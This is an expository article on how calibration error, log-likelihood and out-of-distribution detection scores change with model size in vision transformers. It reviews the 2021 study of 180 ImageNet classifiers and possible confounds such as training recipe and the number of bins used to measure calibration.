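# Calibration and out-of-distribution detection in vision transformers as model size grows

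## How calibration and out-of-distribution detection are measured

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list and gives a probability for that choice, called its confidence. When the pictures show listed classes, a calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. When a picture shows something that is not on the list, the model still outputs a listed class, but ideally with a confidence low enough to identify the picture as unfamiliar. Identifying such pictures is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a doctor relies on both calibration and OOD detection.

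*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer (ViT), a type of image model. The largest version in that paper had 632 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By 2023 Google researchers had trained one with almost 22 billion. Accuracy rose over that period, but whether the models' confidence also became more trustworthy depends a good deal on the measure used.

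### From image to probabilities

A ViT cuts an image into square patches, whereas earlier image models were mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches of $P \times P$ pixels, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of $D$ numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts one more vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

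The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step mixes into every vector a weighted combination of all the vectors in the sequence, and a small two-layer network then processes each vector by itself. After the last layer the class token's vector, $D$ numbers long, stands for the whole image. An output layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights to produce one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

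$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_k p_k$$

The model predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them become large differences in probability. With two classes, a logit difference of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.9.

Training has two stages. Pretraining uses a very large labelled collection, such as ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) or JFT-300M, Google's in-house set of 303 million images. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a smaller task, in most of this literature ImageNet itself, with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the pretraining output layer with a new one whose weights were all zero, then continued training. Zero weights give every class the same logit, so the model starts fine-tuning with a confidence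 of 0.001 on every image. The finished model's confidence depends on how far training then pushes the logits apart. They also fine-tuned at higher resolution, which increases the number of patches (to 1,024 for ViT-L/16 at 512 pixels), so they interpolated the position vectors to fit the larger grid. Linear probing, an alternative that needs less compute, leaves the pretrained network frozen and trains only the new output layer.

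### What the size names mean

A name such as ViT-L/16 gives the network's size, then the side length of each patch in pixels. Smaller patches mean the network has more of them to process, which takes more computation but leaves the number of parameters nearly unchanged. For example, L/16 processes four times as many patches as L/32.

| Name | Parameters (millions) | Usual patch size |
|---|---|---|
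| S (Small) | about 22 | 16 or 32 |
| B (Base) | 86 | 16 or 32 |
| L (Large) | 307 | 16 or 32 |
| H (Huge) | 632 | 14 |
| g | about 1,000 | 14 |
| G | 1,843 | 14 |
| e | 3,926 | 14 |
| 22B | 21,743 | 14 |

ViT-g and ViT-G are different models. ViT-G comes from *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), and ViT-e comes from *PaLI* (2022), where it processes the images in a combined language and image model. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues introduced ViT-22B in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). It has 48 layers, the same as ViT-G, but its vectors are 6,144 numbers long, compared with 1,664 for ViT-G.

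When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained only on ImageNet, their Large models did worse than their Base models. The two were about level with ImageNet-21k, and the larger models showed their full advantage only with JFT-300M. For this reason, the largest models are usually pretrained on the largest datasets, so a trend in confidence across the table above may reflect the pretraining data as well as model size.

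### Calibration error and log-likelihood

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which

$$P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) calls this top-label calibration because it concerns only the probability of the predicted class. A stricter condition would require every probability in the output to be calibrated, including those for classes the model did not predict.

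No test set has enough images at a confidence of exactly 0.8137 to check the definition point by point. Researchers therefore sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, and in each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

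If a fifth of predictions fall into a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the expected calibration error (ECE). An ECE of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

Papers bin predictions differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) describes further variants, including a classwise ECE that bins the probabilities of each class separately. ECE values from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable, especially because binning biases the estimate.

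A deeper limitation is that a model can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe a model that ignores the image and always outputs each class's frequency as its probability. With 1,000 equally common classes, it would report a confidence of 0.001, be right one time in a thousand, and have an ECE of zero.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does not have this loophole. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class $y_i$ of each image $x_i$:

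$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Only the true probabilities minimise the expected negative log-likelihood (NLL), so NLL is a proper scoring rule. Its drawback is that it combines accuracy and calibration in one number. It also heavily penalises very low probabilities for the true class. The loss is 6.9 when the true class has a probability of 0.001, ten times the loss at 0.5.

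A two-class task shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose that model A is right on 80% of images and has a confidence of 0.9 on every one of them, and that model B is right on 90% and has a confidence of 0.8 throughout. Each model fills a single bin, and in each the gap is 0.1, so both have an ECE of 0.10. Their NLLs are

$$\text{A: } -(0.8\ln 0.9 + 0.2\ln 0.1) \approx 0.545 \qquad \text{B: } -(0.9\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2) \approx 0.362$$

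Model A's confidence is above its accuracy and model B's is below, but ECE ignores the direction of the gap. B has a much lower NLL, mostly because it makes fewer mistakes. If each model's confidence equalled its accuracy, the NLLs would be 0.500 for A and 0.325 for B, so miscalibration adds only about 0.044 to A's NLL and 0.037 to B's. A lower NLL alone is therefore weak evidence that a larger vision transformer is better calibrated than a smaller one.

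### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration is of this kind, with confidence uniformly too high or too low, and a single number can correct it. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy do too. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled images held out from training.

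For model A the gap between the two logits is ln 9, about 2.20, and a confidence of 0.8 needs a gap of ln 4, about 1.39. The right temperature is therefore 1.58. For model B it is 0.63. After scaling, both models have an ECE of zero.

The correction holds for images like those used to set the temperature. If blur cut model A's accuracy to 60% without changing its logits, its scaled confidence would still be 0.8 and its ECE would be 0.20, which is lower than the 0.30 without scaling but still high.

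### Changed images and unknown classes

The standard clean test is the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 images across the 1,000 classes. For images that look different from the training data but show the same classes, the main test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by running the validation images through 15 kinds of synthetic damage:

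- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each kind of corruption comes at five severities, giving 75 damaged copies of the validation set. Every damaged image has a clean original with the same label, so researchers can track accuracy and confidence on the same images as the damage increases. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions. They also supplied one extra type per group, and papers differ on whether to include those. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) averages over 19 types, while Ovadia and colleagues used 16.

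Three other sets contain real photographs or artwork. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2 for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting 10,000 new images with the original procedure, and found that accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on them. ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), contains 7,500 natural photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, all misclassified by ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains 30,000 artistic renditions, such as cartoons, of 200 ImageNet classes.

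These are all cases of distribution shift, in which the images change but the classes stay the same. Every image still has a correct label, so ECE and NLL still apply. The ideal model's confidence falls exactly as fast as its accuracy, so it should remain highly confident on images it can still recognise, such as a blurred photo of a dog.

Calibration error has no useful meaning for images of unknown classes, because every class the model can output is wrong and there is no accuracy for confidence to match. Tests with these images instead measure whether some score separates them from ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a test of this kind, ImageNet-O, with 2,000 images of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 nonetheless classified with high confidence. For instance, ImageNet has a class for triceratops but not for Tyrannosaurus rex, so any class the model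 outputs for a tyrannosaur is wrong. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" for both images of unknown classes and shifted images of known classes, though the term fits unknown classes better. Using it for both is confusing because a model can do well on one kind of image and badly on the other.

An "unknown" class here is one absent from the classifier's output list, though the model may well have seen it during pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues drew ImageNet-O from ImageNet-22K, the larger parent dataset, and warn that the test becomes trivial for models trained on it. Vision transformers are often pretrained on a closely related dataset.

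### Scores for unknown classes

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each image a score, which is higher for images that seem to belong to a known class. The simplest score is the model's confidence, called the maximum softmax probability in this setting. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

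To grade a detector without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives as the cut-off moves. It has a plain reading as the chance that a random known-class image gets a higher score than a random unknown-class image:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x_{\text{known}}) > s(x_{\text{unknown}})\bigr)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the known image scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

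AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence would greatly increase a model's ECE but leave its AUROC unchanged, so good calibration does not imply good detection, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 0.91, far too high for inputs that contain no digit. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the AUROC was 0.90.

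The other score that matters for vision transformers works on the features, the vector just before the output layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training images through the finished network and compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, together with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how features vary around their class means. The score of a new image $x$ with features $f(x)$ is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

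$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

The inverse covariance rescales the space so that a deviation counts for more in directions where known images vary little. Mahalanobis distance is preferable to confidence because an image can lie far from every class and still fall well to one side of the boundary between two of them, in which case the softmax gives it high confidence. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and street-view house numbers as the unknown images, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.899 for maximum softmax probability and 0.939 for the plain Mahalanobis score. Adjusting the input image slightly and combining scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.991. In a ViT, the natural choice for $f(x)$ is the final class-token vector, which depends as much on pretraining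 as on fine-tuning.

### The evidence from convolutional networks

The idea that larger networks are worse calibrated goes back to Guo and colleagues in 2017. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet got fewer test images wrong (27.8%, against 44.9% for LeNet), but its ECE was higher (0.165, against 0.049), and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

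Those two networks differ in many ways besides size, so they ran a better test within the ResNet family, varying the depth at a fixed 64 filters per layer and then the number of filters at a fixed 14 layers. ECE grew with capacity both times. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can reduce the loss, which is the NLL, only by raising confidence. They saw this in a variant of the 110-layer network that skips layers at random during training. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. ECE was also higher with batch normalization, a technique that stabilises training, and with a weak penalty on large weights (weight decay). They avoided claiming that any of these relationships is causal.

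Their table also shows how much temperature scaling helped the large networks, which later citations tend to leave out. It reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, below the 0.020 that LeNet reached with the same treatment. On ImageNet, it reduced a 152-layer ResNet's ECE from 0.055 to 0.019. Most of the miscalibration in the large networks was uniform overconfidence, which adjusting a single parameter could remove, at least on clean images.

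In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 80 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images (16 corruption types at five severities) and compared several ways of improving the predicted probabilities. The table shows the spread of ECE across the corrupted versions for the plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, and an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

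| ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse with every method as the corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling helped, but at the median it removed less than a third of the calibration error. Guo and colleagues had found that it removed about two thirds on clean images. The ensemble stayed far better calibrated but needed ten times the computation. Because ten networks also have ten times the parameters, Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the added capacity explained the gain. They doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, but under medium to strong corruption the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

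When vision transformers arrived, the common view was that a bigger network would be more overconfident and that extra size would not improve its calibration on corrupted images. This view was based on convolutional networks that were small by later standards, most of which had been trained only on images from the task being tested.

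## The 2021 comparison of 180 image classifiers

In 2021 Minderer and colleagues at Google Research tested whether that view still held for the newest image models. They measured 180 classifiers from 16 families on 79 test sets: the clean ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, and the 75 corrupted copies of the validation set in ImageNet-C. On clean images, the larger models in most families had slightly higher calibration error, a weak form of the old pattern. On heavily corrupted images, the larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

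### The models and the procedure

The main analysis covers seven of the 16 families, so its conclusions about size rest on a handful of models in each. ViT has five: B/32, B/16, L/32, L/16 and H/14. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) introduced their natural comparison, a family of large ResNets called BiT. The BiT model R101x3 is a ResNet with 101 layers, each three times the usual width. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model of the same name that cuts images into patches as a ViT does but has no attention step. Instead, small two-layer networks combine information across patches and then within each patch.

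| Family | Design | Pretraining data | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | attention | labelled images | 87 to 633 |
| MLP-Mixer | neither attention nor convolutions | labelled images | 60 to 590 |
| BiT | convolutional | labelled images | 26 to 937 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | convolutional | social media images with hashtags | 88 to 829 |
| SimCLR | convolutional | images without labels | 26 to 384 |
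| CLIP | convolutional or attention | images with text | 26 to 88 |
| AlexNet (2012) | convolutional | none | 62 |

Each of these models was trained on the ImageNet training set at some stage, except CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. Minderer and colleagues ordered the models in each family by pretraining compute, because parameter counts don't reflect the effect of patch size. For example, ViT-B/16 took about four times as much compute to pretrain as ViT-B/32 and is more accurate.

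The 2021 comparison used a random 20% of the ImageNet validation set, 10,000 images, to fit one temperature for each model, and computed every result on the other 40,000. It also excluded the corrupted versions of those 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, so the test contained no altered copies of images used for fitting. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, it kept only the logits of the 200 classes in each set. Each of its 100 equal-count bins held 400 clean images.

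The study reports ECE before and after temperature scaling, and most of its claims about model size use the scaled values, because uniform overconfidence or underconfidence can hide other differences between models. A model whose confidence is too low everywhere will seem better calibrated as image quality drops, because its accuracy falls towards its confidence. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in the study trained with label smoothing (slightly softened labels), behaved this way before temperature scaling.

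### Clean images

Before temperature scaling, the ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT models overlapped on a plot of ECE against classification error. They were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the large convolutional networks that Guo and colleagues measured in 2017. This result alone was evidence that calibration does not steadily worsen as accuracy improves.

After temperature scaling, each model family formed a separate band on the plot. Within a band, larger models had lower error and slightly higher ECE. At any given accuracy, ViT models had lower ECE than BiT models. ViT and MLP-Mixer models made up much of the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and calibration.

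From the smallest ViT to the largest, accuracy improved much more than calibration worsened. The error rate on clean images fell by 7.6 percentage points, from 19.4% for ViT-B/32 to 11.8% for ViT-H/14. ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 0.7 points, from 0.010 to 0.017. That difference is so small that the number of bins can determine which model appears better calibrated. The ResNeXt-WSL family was the one exception, with larger models both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues left the reason to future research.

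Comparing the two ViTs, B/32 and H/14, doesn't isolate the effect of size, because they also differ in patch size and pretraining. Their error rates match those that Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported for versions pretrained on JFT-300M, where B/32 made 7 passes over the data and H/14 made 14. H/14 uses much smaller patches and has about seven times the parameters of B/32, but its pretraining took 77 times the computation. The comparison also covers ViTs only up to H/14's 633 million parameters, far fewer than the later ViT-22B has.

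### Corrupted images

Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error on ImageNet-C for each family, with one point per model at each severity from 0 (clean) to 5. After temperature scaling, error and ECE both increased with severity in every family. Most models were slightly overconfident on clean images and became more so under corruption, and a temperature fitted on clean images cannot correct the extra overconfidence.

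Within a family, the plot shows that the larger model makes fewer errors than the smaller one at every severity. Its ECE is slightly higher at severity 0 but grows more slowly as severity rises, and is lower than the smaller model's at high severity. A companion plot comparing the sizes at each severity shows the same reversal, which is clearest after temperature scaling because differences in average confidence no longer obscure it.

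Ovadia and colleagues had earlier seen no such gain from widening their CIFAR-10 networks, though those networks were far smaller and were not pretrained on a large dataset.

How much of the reversal is simply a result of better accuracy? Minderer and colleagues fitted a curve to each family's results on the individual corruptions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \approx a \cdot (\text{classification error})^{k}$$

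The fitted values are $a = 0.09$ and $k = 0.98$ for ViT, and $a = 0.23$ and $k = 1.31$ for BiT. Because $k$ is close to 1 for ViT, its ECE on corrupted images is roughly 9% of its error rate. At an error rate of 50%, the curves give an ECE of about 0.046 for ViT and 0.093 for BiT.

The ViT curve pools all five sizes, which suggests a possible explanation for the reversal. At a fixed severity, a large ViT makes fewer mistakes than a small one, and in this family fewer mistakes go with a lower ECE. If this fully explains the reversal, a small ViT on mildly blurred images would be about as well calibrated as a large ViT on badly blurred ones, provided they had the same error rate. Users of the larger model would benefit just as much, but the better calibration would be a by-product of accuracy rather than a separate improvement in how the model sets its confidence.

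The results on clean images do not fit this account. The ViT curve would predict ECE to fall from 0.018 for B/32 to 0.011 for H/14, but the measured ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.017. Minderer and colleagues also point out that some link between error and ECE is to be expected, because random noise in a model's outputs increases both.

### New photographs and artwork

Researchers can vary the strength of synthetic corruption in steps, but few real images are degraded in that way. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, Minderer and colleagues again found that models with lower error tended to have lower ECE. The model families that were best calibrated on clean images were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted datasets. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier found that methods for improving calibration often lose their advantage under shift, so the differences between families might also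 have disappeared.

The margin between ViT and BiT was much smaller on the test sets other than ImageNet-C. Fitting the same curve to these sets gave $a = 0.25$ and $k = 1.31$ for ViT, and $a = 0.28$ and $k = 1.32$ for BiT. At an error rate of 0.5, the fitted ECE is 0.10 for ViT and 0.11 for BiT, whereas on ImageNet-C BiT's ECE was twice ViT's. Each family contributes only a few points to these fits, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. ViT's large advantage over BiT under shift therefore appears mainly on synthetic corruptions.

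The size trend has better support on natural images, partly from a separate study. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tested publicly available models that had all been pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Its two ViTs have the same patch size, so comparing them avoids one of the complications in comparing B/32 with H/14. The study also included Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, and ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows many design and training choices from transformers. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes.

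| ECE without temperature scaling | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-L | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.130 | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.103 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.229 | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.076 |

The larger ViT has slightly higher ECE on clean images and on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are close to the originals. On the three harder sets it has lower ECE, and on ImageNet-A its ECE is about half the smaller model's. Minderer and colleagues saw the same pattern as corruption became more severe, but these results come from different copies of the models and from images without synthetic corruption. Lower ECE again came with higher accuracy on ImageNet-A, where the larger model was right 47% of the time and the smaller one 24%.

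Pinto and colleagues write that ECE typically decreases with size within a family. This was true of their ConvNeXt and Swin models on clean images, but not of ViT or BiT. BiT's ECE on clean images rose from 0.035 for the smallest model to 0.094 for the largest.

### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

Because ECE depends on binning, Minderer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two measures that need no bins. One was NLL. The other was the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and an ideal answer that gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0:

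$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k(x_i) - \mathbb{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like NLL, but it cannot exceed 2 for any image, so a few very bad predictions cannot dominate the average.

Both scores also reflect accuracy, so Minderer and colleagues used regression to predict each score from classification error and looked at the residual, the part that error does not predict. A negative residual means that a model's probabilities are better than usual for its error rate.

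The differences between families found with ECE generally held up, so they are not caused by ECE's binning. They are also small. On ImageNet-C the residuals were at most a few tenths of a unit of NLL, while the NLL itself reached about 4 under the heaviest corruption. Once a model's error rate is known, its family adds only a little information about its NLL.

The residuals are weaker evidence for the size trend. Models in the same family have quite different error rates, so they fall at different points along the fitted line. If the true relation between error and NLL bends where the fitted line does not, the bend will look like an effect of size.

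They also varied how they estimated ECE, using 15 or 100 bins, bins of equal width or equal count, and squared or absolute gaps. The exact ranking of models shifted between versions, but the same families tended to stay on the Pareto frontier.

### Pretraining data and training length

ViT and BiT models differ in size and in amount of pretraining, and either difference might have explained the gap between the families. Minderer and colleagues ruled out size because no BiT model of any size reached the ViT band. To test pretraining, they compared BiT models pretrained on three datasets of very different sizes. The table gives these models' ECE on clean images after temperature scaling.

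| Pretraining images | BiT-R50x1 (26 million parameters) | BiT-R101x3 (388 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million (ImageNet-21k) | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million (JFT-300M) | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

More data made the models more accurate, especially the large ones, but had no consistent effect on ECE. The smaller model's three ECE values are practically identical. The larger model has the higher ECE on every dataset, which is the usual trend on clean images.

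The larger model's values vary more across datasets than the phrase "no consistent effect" might suggest. They span 0.0075, slightly more than the 0.007 difference between the smallest and largest ViTs. If a spread of that size counts as noise, the ViT size trend on clean images may be noise too. The trend is more believable because it recurs in most of the families.

The amount of training also differed across the three datasets. Kolesnikov and colleagues had trained for 90 passes over each of the two smaller datasets but only 40 over JFT-300M. To separate the effects of dataset size and training length, Minderer and colleagues trained more BiT models on subsets of between 1 and 13 million images with the number of training steps held constant, then varied the number of steps with the dataset held constant. They gave each model its own complete training schedule rather than taking snapshots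 from one long run, because the learning rate would have been too high at the early snapshots.

The number of images again made no consistent difference, but training length did. With ten times as many steps, BiT-R101x3's error fell from 0.232 to 0.176, while its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028. Minderer and colleagues describe this as a move within the BiT band rather than towards the ViT band, and say it therefore does not explain the gap between the families.

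Training length matters more for the size trend than Minderer and colleagues acknowledge. With the number of parameters fixed, longer training lowered error and slightly raised ECE, the same pattern that larger models show on clean images. ViT-H/14 was trained for twice as many passes over its data as ViT-B/32, so training length could explain some of the small rise in ECE between them. Separating the effects of size and training length would require ViTs of several sizes, each trained for several lengths, but Minderer and colleagues ran this experiment only on BiT.

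Using BiT also limits the result about data, because BiT is convolutional. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that the accuracy of large ViTs depends heavily on big pretraining sets, so the calibration of these models might also depend on pretraining data more than BiT's does.

### Whether architecture explains the rest

After setting aside size and pretraining as explanations, Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is probably a major determinant of calibration. They noted that the two best calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions. This argument by elimination works only if the families don't differ in other important ways, but the published training recipes show many such differences.

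Kolesnikov and colleagues pretrained BiT for 40 passes over JFT-300M with stochastic gradient descent, the classic method for adjusting a network's parameters. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViT for 7 or 14 passes with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. BiT's fine-tuning on ImageNet also used MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. A blended label is less than fully certain, so MixUp could easily affect confidence. The ViT fine-tuning recipe does not include MixUp.

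ViT and MLP-Mixer, the two best calibrated families, both lack convolutions, but they also share a training recipe, and either could explain their calibration. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained MLP-Mixer much as Dosovitskiy and colleagues had trained ViT, with Adam in pretraining and a very similar fine-tuning schedule.

Kolesnikov and colleagues had trained the BiT models in the main comparison with their own recipe. A better control already existed, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues had trained a set of ResNets on JFT-300M with Adam and the rest of the ViT recipe for their own accuracy comparison. If those ResNets had been as well calibrated as ViTs of the same accuracy, the recipe would have been the more likely cause of the ViTs' calibration. If not, the case for architecture would have been much stronger.

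Pinto and colleagues' results count against the narrower idea that leaving out convolutions helps calibration. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, had lower ECE than ViT-L/16 on all four shifted sets in their table. Swin-L uses attention, but its ECE on clean images was three times that of ViT-L/16. They concluded that neither type of network was clearly better. They did not apply temperature scaling, so part of Swin-L's calibration error on clean images may be uniform over- or underconfidence that a single temperature would correct.

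They also found that BiT's calibration depended on how they prepared the test images. Their standard procedure shrank each image and cut out a 224-pixel square. When they switched to the settings recommended for each model, BiT's clean ECE fell by about half in most cases, and from 0.051 to 0.012 for BiT-R101x1. That model was then both more accurate and slightly better calibrated than ViT-B/16, at least before temperature scaling. In the 2021 comparison, no BiT model had been both more accurate and better calibrated than a ViT after scaling.

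The model families in the 2021 study differed in calibration, and size alone did not explain the differences. But each family combines an architecture, a training recipe and training data, and the experiments varied only some of these. The finding about size is better supported because it compares models within a family, where the architecture is nearly constant and the recipe changes less.

### Whether accuracy or calibration matters more in use

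On clean images, a larger model offers fewer mistakes in exchange for slightly worse calibration. To judge whether that is a good exchange, Minderer and colleagues analysed selective prediction, in which a user either accepts the model's answer or refers the image to a person. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $c$ times as much as a referral. The user refers a share $r$ of the images, those with the lowest confidence, and a share $e(r)$ of the remaining answers are wrong. The average cost per image, counted in referrals, is then

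$$\text{cost} = r + c\,(1-r)\,e(r)$$

With no referrals and $c = 10$, the cost per image is 1.94 for ViT-B/32 and 1.18 for ViT-H/14. Minderer and colleagues compared the two over a wide range of costs and referral rates, and the larger model had the lower cost per image in every case. The more accurate model also had the lower cost in most settings for other families, and for BiT models that differed only in training length.

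They then compared a ResNeXt-WSL model with ViT-B/32, a model from a different family. The ResNeXt's error rate was 0.03 lower, while the ViT's ECE was 0.03 lower. The ResNeXt performed better in most practical settings. Across all the pairs, the better calibrated model outperformed the other only in a few cases, at very high referral rates.

The analysis makes a good case for accuracy, but it hardly tests calibration. Both models in a pair refer the same share of images, so the first term of the cost is the same for both, and $c$ multiplies the second term equally. Which model has the lower cost therefore depends only on $e(r)$, the errors left after the least confident images have gone to a person. Those errors depend on the model's accuracy and on how well its confidence ranks the images. Halving all of a model's confidences would leave the cost unchanged, just as it would leave AUROC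 unchanged.

Calibration matters when the user decides what to refer by reading the confidence as a probability. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a referral, it makes sense to accept only answers with a confidence above 0.9. But if an overconfident model gets only 85% of its answers right when its confidence is 0.95, accepting those answers is on average 1.5 times as bad as referring them. An extra ECE of 0.007 would rarely cause losses like this, but Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 for ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-A and 0.23 for ViT-B/16. On images that hard, a user who sets the cut-off this way has reason to prefer the larger model for its calibration as well as its accuracy.

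## How bin count and average confidence can change the size trend

The number of bins can change which of two models looks better calibrated, and so can each model's average confidence if it hasn't been corrected with temperature scaling. Both matter for the size trend on clean images, where the differences in ECE are small.

### Opposite trends from the same predictions

Minderer and colleagues showed the effect of bin count using BiT models that differed in size, pretraining data and training length. They fine-tuned every model on ImageNet, applied temperature scaling, and plotted ECE against classification error. The points lay close to a straight line, but its direction depended on the number of bins. The more accurate models had higher ECE with few bins and lower ECE with many, although the predictions were the same.

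The main 2021 analysis used 100 bins, and larger BiT models still had higher ECE. Reversing that trend on the same images would therefore probably require more than 100 bins.

Binning causes two errors in opposite directions. The first comes from averaging within a bin. Suppose half the images in a bin have a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90, while the other half have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.72. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.81 across the bin, so the measured gap is zero, although confidence is off by 0.10 in each half. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that with unlimited images this error can only make calibration look better than it is. They also measured the calibration error of a recalibrated convolutional network on 25,000 ImageNet images, using a root-mean-square version of ECE. It was around 0.02 with 15 bins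 and at least twice that with finer bins.

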